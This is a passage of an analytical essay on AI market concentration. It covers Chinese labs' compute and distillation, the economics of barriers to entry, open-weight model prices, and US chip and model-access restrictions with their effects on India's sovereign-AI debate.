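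DeepSeek is trying to keep up. The Information reported that it spent $1.6 billion in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, it would spend about $2.7 billion over the full year, and OpenAI would outspend it by about 18 to one, compared with about 100 to one in 2025. This ratio understates the gap, because DeepSeek's figure includes chips that it bought outright and will use for years. Chinese developers also have less income to pay for such growth. Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

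The followers' lag is surprisingly short given these differences. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity was equivalent to 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would have had about as much as OpenAI had in the spring of 2024. If model quality depended only on computing capacity, that company's models would be about a year and a half behind. The measured lags are less than half as long, so copying, distillation and improvements in method that reach everyone must be helping followers considerably.

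This also suggests why a developer with a tenfold disadvantage might not fall further behind. As long as its computing grows as fast as the leader's, it stays about the same number of months behind. In April Epoch AI tentatively explained the stable gap this way, and expected it to narrow little over the next two or three years, partly because of American chip controls. The leaders can also make more use of the best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if the computing ratio stayed the same.

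### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation saves computing because the weaker model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, which it might otherwise have had to find by long trial and error. A developer can collect these solutions by sending the stronger model many questions, and it can need relatively little data. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, while V4 Pro's pre-training used over 8,000 times as many. Epoch AI also estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

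In DeepSeek's own experiments, a model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition after training on R1's outputs, not far below R1 itself, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind but worse elsewhere. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings probably still needs large-scale training by trial and error.

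Developers routinely distil their own models. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then combined their skills in V4 by having it learn from them. The dispute is about using a competitor's outputs this way without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission.

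On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms…* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals…* (2026). Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not answer the complaint that the companies used American models without permission.

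Reuters's sources also disagreed about how much of the Chinese models' progress came from distillation. An unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason the models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving is compatible with either view, since a saving of that size could be the largest single factor and still leave much of the progress unexplained. A developer that uses distillation must also still design a model such as K3 and pay for its pre-training.

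The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusation that Moonshot copied American models, which the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had also made. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so they offer little hacking ability to copy. But Moonshot may have trained K3 less on hacking. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, rating its general ability close to that of a six-month-old American model and its hacking close to that of a four-month-old one. K3's uneven results are therefore weak evidence of copying.

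If a challenger does depend on OpenAI's outputs, Altman's remark is more plausible as a claim about the most advanced models. The challenger cannot overtake OpenAI by imitating it, and its costs are low partly because OpenAI has already paid for some of the work. OpenAI can also delay the challenger further by keeping its best model to itself or limiting it to chosen customers. But this dependence gives less support to the remark as advice to founders, because a model that is six months behind may be all a customer needs, however its developer trained it.

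Anandan's team would not have to use OpenAI's outputs either. Epoch AI lists several strong Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, as having weights without restrictions on use, so the team could distil one of those. It would then be learning from a model whose developer is itself following the leading labs, and relying on companies like DeepSeek to keep publishing, which they may not do. Meta, for example, argued publicly for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 it was reportedly planning to keep its next one closed, at least at first.

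## What the remark implies about barriers to entry and concentration

Altman's remark applies differently to the frontier market, where customers pay for the best model available, and the follower market, where they accept a model some months behind if it is cheap enough. Anandan's $10 million was never enough for the frontier market. It goes further in the follower market than it did in 2023, but a newcomer there now has to compete with rivals that charge very little.

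### Why training costs favour a few firms

A month before Altman spoke in Delhi, a leaked memo by a Google engineer claimed almost the opposite. The engineer wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", because people working on open models could match them cheaply. Vipra and Korinek (2023) disagreed in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*.

Their argument starts with costs. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, while each extra answer costs little. If F is the cost of training, c the cost of serving a million tokens, and q the number of millions of tokens sold, then

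average cost per million tokens = F / q + c.

Suppose that training costs $100 million, roughly the estimate for GPT-4 that Vipra and Korinek cite, and that serving a million tokens costs $1. A company that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $2 per million. A rival with an equally good model that sells 10 trillion has an average cost of $11. The larger company can charge $3 per million and make a profit, but a rival that matches that price cannot recover what it spent on training.

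Vipra and Korinek concluded that the frontier market tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one firm can supply it more cheaply than several can. They expected one or a few firms to lead, with intense competition among models behind the frontier.

OpenAI's lead was less secure than it looked in 2023. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported that by November 2024, 16 labs had beaten the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on people's votes. The top four models were so close that the first had only about a 58% chance of beating the fourth on a given request. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took xAI's rise as a sign that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", which still excluded Anandan's three engineers.

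Strong competition among the leaders doesn't make entry easier for a newcomer with little money. When products are nearly identical, each firm gains by undercutting the others, until the price barely covers the cost of serving customers. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the leading labs were close to it in 2024. At that price nothing is left to pay for training, so a company survives only if investors or another business covers the loss.

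Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the market for supplying language models to companies' own software, according to a 2025 estimate cited in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). That is closer to Vipra and Korinek's forecast than to the Google engineer's, though it is not a monopoly.

### Which barriers have risen since 2023

| Barrier | Frontier market | Follower market |
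|---|---|---|
| Capital | much higher | lower for a given level of ability |
| Chips | higher | dearer per hour, but a given ability needs fewer hours |
| Experimental know-how | higher, because leading labs publish less | lower, because DeepSeek and others publish their methods |
| Data | higher | higher for web text, partly offset by distillation |
| Distribution | higher | higher for consumer apps, low for sales to software developers |

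OpenAI now spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, but the final run of Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, cost about $2.75 million, according to Lu and colleagues.

The leading labs are buying so much computing that chips have become harder to get. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also offers a naive illustration, not a forecast, in which the two would go from 20% to about 80% within five years if their use grew a third faster than world supply.

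The two companies are also the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in the price of a GPU-hour in early 2026. At $2.60 per GPU-hour, rather than the $2 assumed earlier, $10 million buys about 3.8 million GPU-hours instead of five million. Even xAI, the best example of successful entry, has agreed to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic, though it is expanding another for itself.

OpenAI kept the size and design of GPT-4 secret, citing competition as well as safety, and Google did the same with PaLM 2. DeepSeek has published papers on its methods, but reading them does not give a follower a working training system. Lu and colleagues, who include developers of public models in Singapore and Switzerland, say that nobody can simply buy the software for very large training runs, and that good software can double a team's efficiency. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B stopped unexpectedly 419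 times in 54 days, and a team that restarts slowly after such interruptions pays for thousands of idle chips.

Training data has become harder to collect from the web. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites block the programs OpenAI uses to gather text. Developers can generate artificial data instead, but that takes computing power, so it favours the same rich companies.

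Distribution may be the hardest barrier for an Indian consumer app. OpenAI (2026) reports more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India, and Google and Microsoft have built their models into office software that people already use. Software developers can switch models more easily. DeepSeek's V4 accepts requests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so a developer can try it without rewriting much code.

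### What cheap open models do to prices

The case against lasting concentration rests on prices like those in The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, which date from V4's launch in April 2026. The last column gives the cost of a job with three million input tokens and one million output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
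|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $3.48 | $8.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $15 | $24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $25 | $40 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $45 |

GPT-5.5 costs about five times as much as V4 Pro for this job and 64 times as much as V4 Flash. The difference shrinks if the cheaper model needs more tokens or attempts to finish the same work, and disappears if an engineer has to spend an hour fixing the result.

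DeepSeek's V4 is an open-weight model with a permissive licence, so any company with enough chips can run it and sell access. This prevents DeepSeek from charging much more than the cost of serving customers. The existing weights would still be available if DeepSeek stopped publishing. A market leader that wants to charge more has to offer something V4 can't.

Open models seem to push down the price of abilities the leading developers had several months ago, while customers have so far kept paying a large premium for the newest ones. OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in the 20 months after it released GPT-4, according to Korinek and Vipra, but it charges twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The leaders have to keep spending on new models to earn the premium.

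A team like Anandan's can build on V4, as it could on V3, but if it trains its own general-purpose model, it has to win over customers who could use V4 Flash for 28 cents per million output tokens. In the follower market, DeepSeek is a more immediate problem for such a team than OpenAI. The team would need an advantage over DeepSeek, such as better performance in Hindi or access to a hospital's records.

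### Forecast or deterrent?

Wadhwa and Gupta suspected that big technology companies discourage challengers because it suits them. An email revealed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman*, gives that suspicion some support. Willison (2026), a software developer and AI blogger, quotes Altman telling OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022 that the company would like to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Altman wanted to release it before Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, or anyone else released a similar one. He thought this would discourage others from publishing similar models, and added that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

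The email shows that Altman saw an advantage in making it harder for rivals to raise money. Eight months later, in Delhi, he gave a discouraging answer to a man whose job was funding new efforts. The email makes it more plausible that he meant to deter people there too.

The email is still weak evidence about the remark, because it concerned a product release. A free model gives investors a reason to hold back by taking revenue that a rival might have earned, while a comment on stage deters them only if they believe it. Altman also told founders to try anyway, which suggests he wasn't aiming to stop them.

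The high cost of frontier training supports what Altman said about competing with OpenAI, whatever his motive. He most likely meant it as a forecast, which also happened to suit his company. If he meant to deter Anandan, he failed, since Peak XV later backed Sarvam.

The plan in the email also resembles what DeepSeek and Moonshot have since done to OpenAI. By giving away capable models, they make it harder for anyone, including OpenAI, to charge much for a follower model.

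### Barriers set by governments

Vipra and Korinek worried that leading companies would ask for regulation that smaller rivals could not afford to comply with, and noted that Altman had called for more regulation. In 2026, however, the US government created the most important new barriers, and one of them affected a leading American lab.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access…* (2026). Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips without importing them. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs,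 distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At their recent pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would release about seven leading models in that year. The rule would also leave Indian developers who build on Chinese open-weight models with fewer new ones to use.

The government restricted models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for everyone to comply, but its other models stayed available. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It objected that the method it had seen revealed only minor software flaws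 that other public models could also find.

The interruption was short. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The company also promised to let federal agencies test its frontier models before release.

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the order started an argument there similar to the one in 2023. Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI* quotes Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, urging Indian organisations to adopt smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese. The investor TV Mohandas Pai wanted ₹50,000 crore, about $5 billion, for AI and other advanced technology. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for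 a fund of that size every year. Each year's fund would be a tenth of what OpenAI has committed to computing in 2026.

Others thought India should concentrate on using models to build applications. Outlook Business named Nilekani and N Chandrasekaran, chairman of the Tata Group's holding company, among them. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) contrasted Nilekani's view with a warning about "technological colonisation" from Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam. Chandrasekaran and Raghavan both had a commercial interest in their positions, since Tata is a partner of OpenAI and Sarvam sells Indian models.

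In *The fable lesson*, Yadav (2026) argued that India lacks the computing power and the chip industry to match the frontier, and should use the size of its market as leverage instead. He is probably right that India can't match the frontier. But leverage over AI companies would not have helped in June, because Anthropic also opposed the order and India would have had to persuade the US government.

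*Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar) reports that the Indian government began working on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control. This would address India's dependence on foreign chips and software as well as foreign models, which Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) describes. Sarvam, for example, trained its Indian models on Nvidia chips. A foreign government can therefore make it harder for India to train new models, although it cannot switch off the ones India already holds.

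### Buying, adapting or training from scratch

A small firm faces much the same choice as the governments for which Lu and colleagues wrote their framework. The quickest option is to buy access to a model on a provider's servers, which takes almost no hardware. The provider can then raise the price, change the model or suspend the service without warning. A customer can reduce some of these risks by paying for a private copy, or by keeping its own documents in a separate database that the model draws on.

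A developer can also download an open-weight model and continue training it on local text. The developer keeps the resulting weights and can run them without anyone's permission. Training from scratch gives the most control, including over which data the model learns from, but it costs far more.

Training a model from scratch can take almost 80 times as much computing as adapting an existing one of the same size. Switzerland's Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, was trained from scratch in about six million GPU-hours, or $12 million at $2 an hour. SEA-LION's Singaporean developers adapted a Llama model of the same size for South-East Asian languages in about 76,000 GPU-hours, or $152,000 at the same rate. Neither cost includes salaries or failed experiments.

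SEA-LION's developers trained their first models from scratch in 2023, partly to learn how and partly because the licence for Meta's original Llama barred commercial use. They switched to adapting open models once better ones with looser licences appeared. They later moved from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in Southeast Asia wanted models that were cheaper to run.

The best argument for training from scratch anyway is what Lu and colleagues call "capability debt". Teams learn by running experiments and making mistakes, so a country that waits may find it harder to catch up even if computing gets cheaper. This is a good reason for India to support a few efforts like Sarvam's, and to buy or adapt models for most other purposes. The argument is weak for a firm with $10 million, because it would spend most of its money on learning. It would usually do better to buy the best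 model for difficult work and keep an adapted open-weight model ready in case it loses access.

OpenAI wants Indian customers to see buying from it as compatible with sovereignty. In February 2026 it launched OpenAI for India, a programme that it said would build "sovereign AI capabilities" with the Tata Group and other partners. OpenAI will be the first customer of a data-centre business owned by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), starting with 100 megawatts and possibly growing to a gigawatt. Tata plans to give ChatGPT to hundreds of thousands of TCS employees, and OpenAI also has partnerships with companies such as the payments firm PhonePe.

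Data centres in India would let customers keep their data in the country and get faster answers, but they would not give India control of the models. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a similar order against OpenAI would cover Indians using a server in Mumbai. TCS has also agreed to provide Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 of its employees. A second supplier protects TCS if the first raises its prices or has an outage, but the US government could restrict both.
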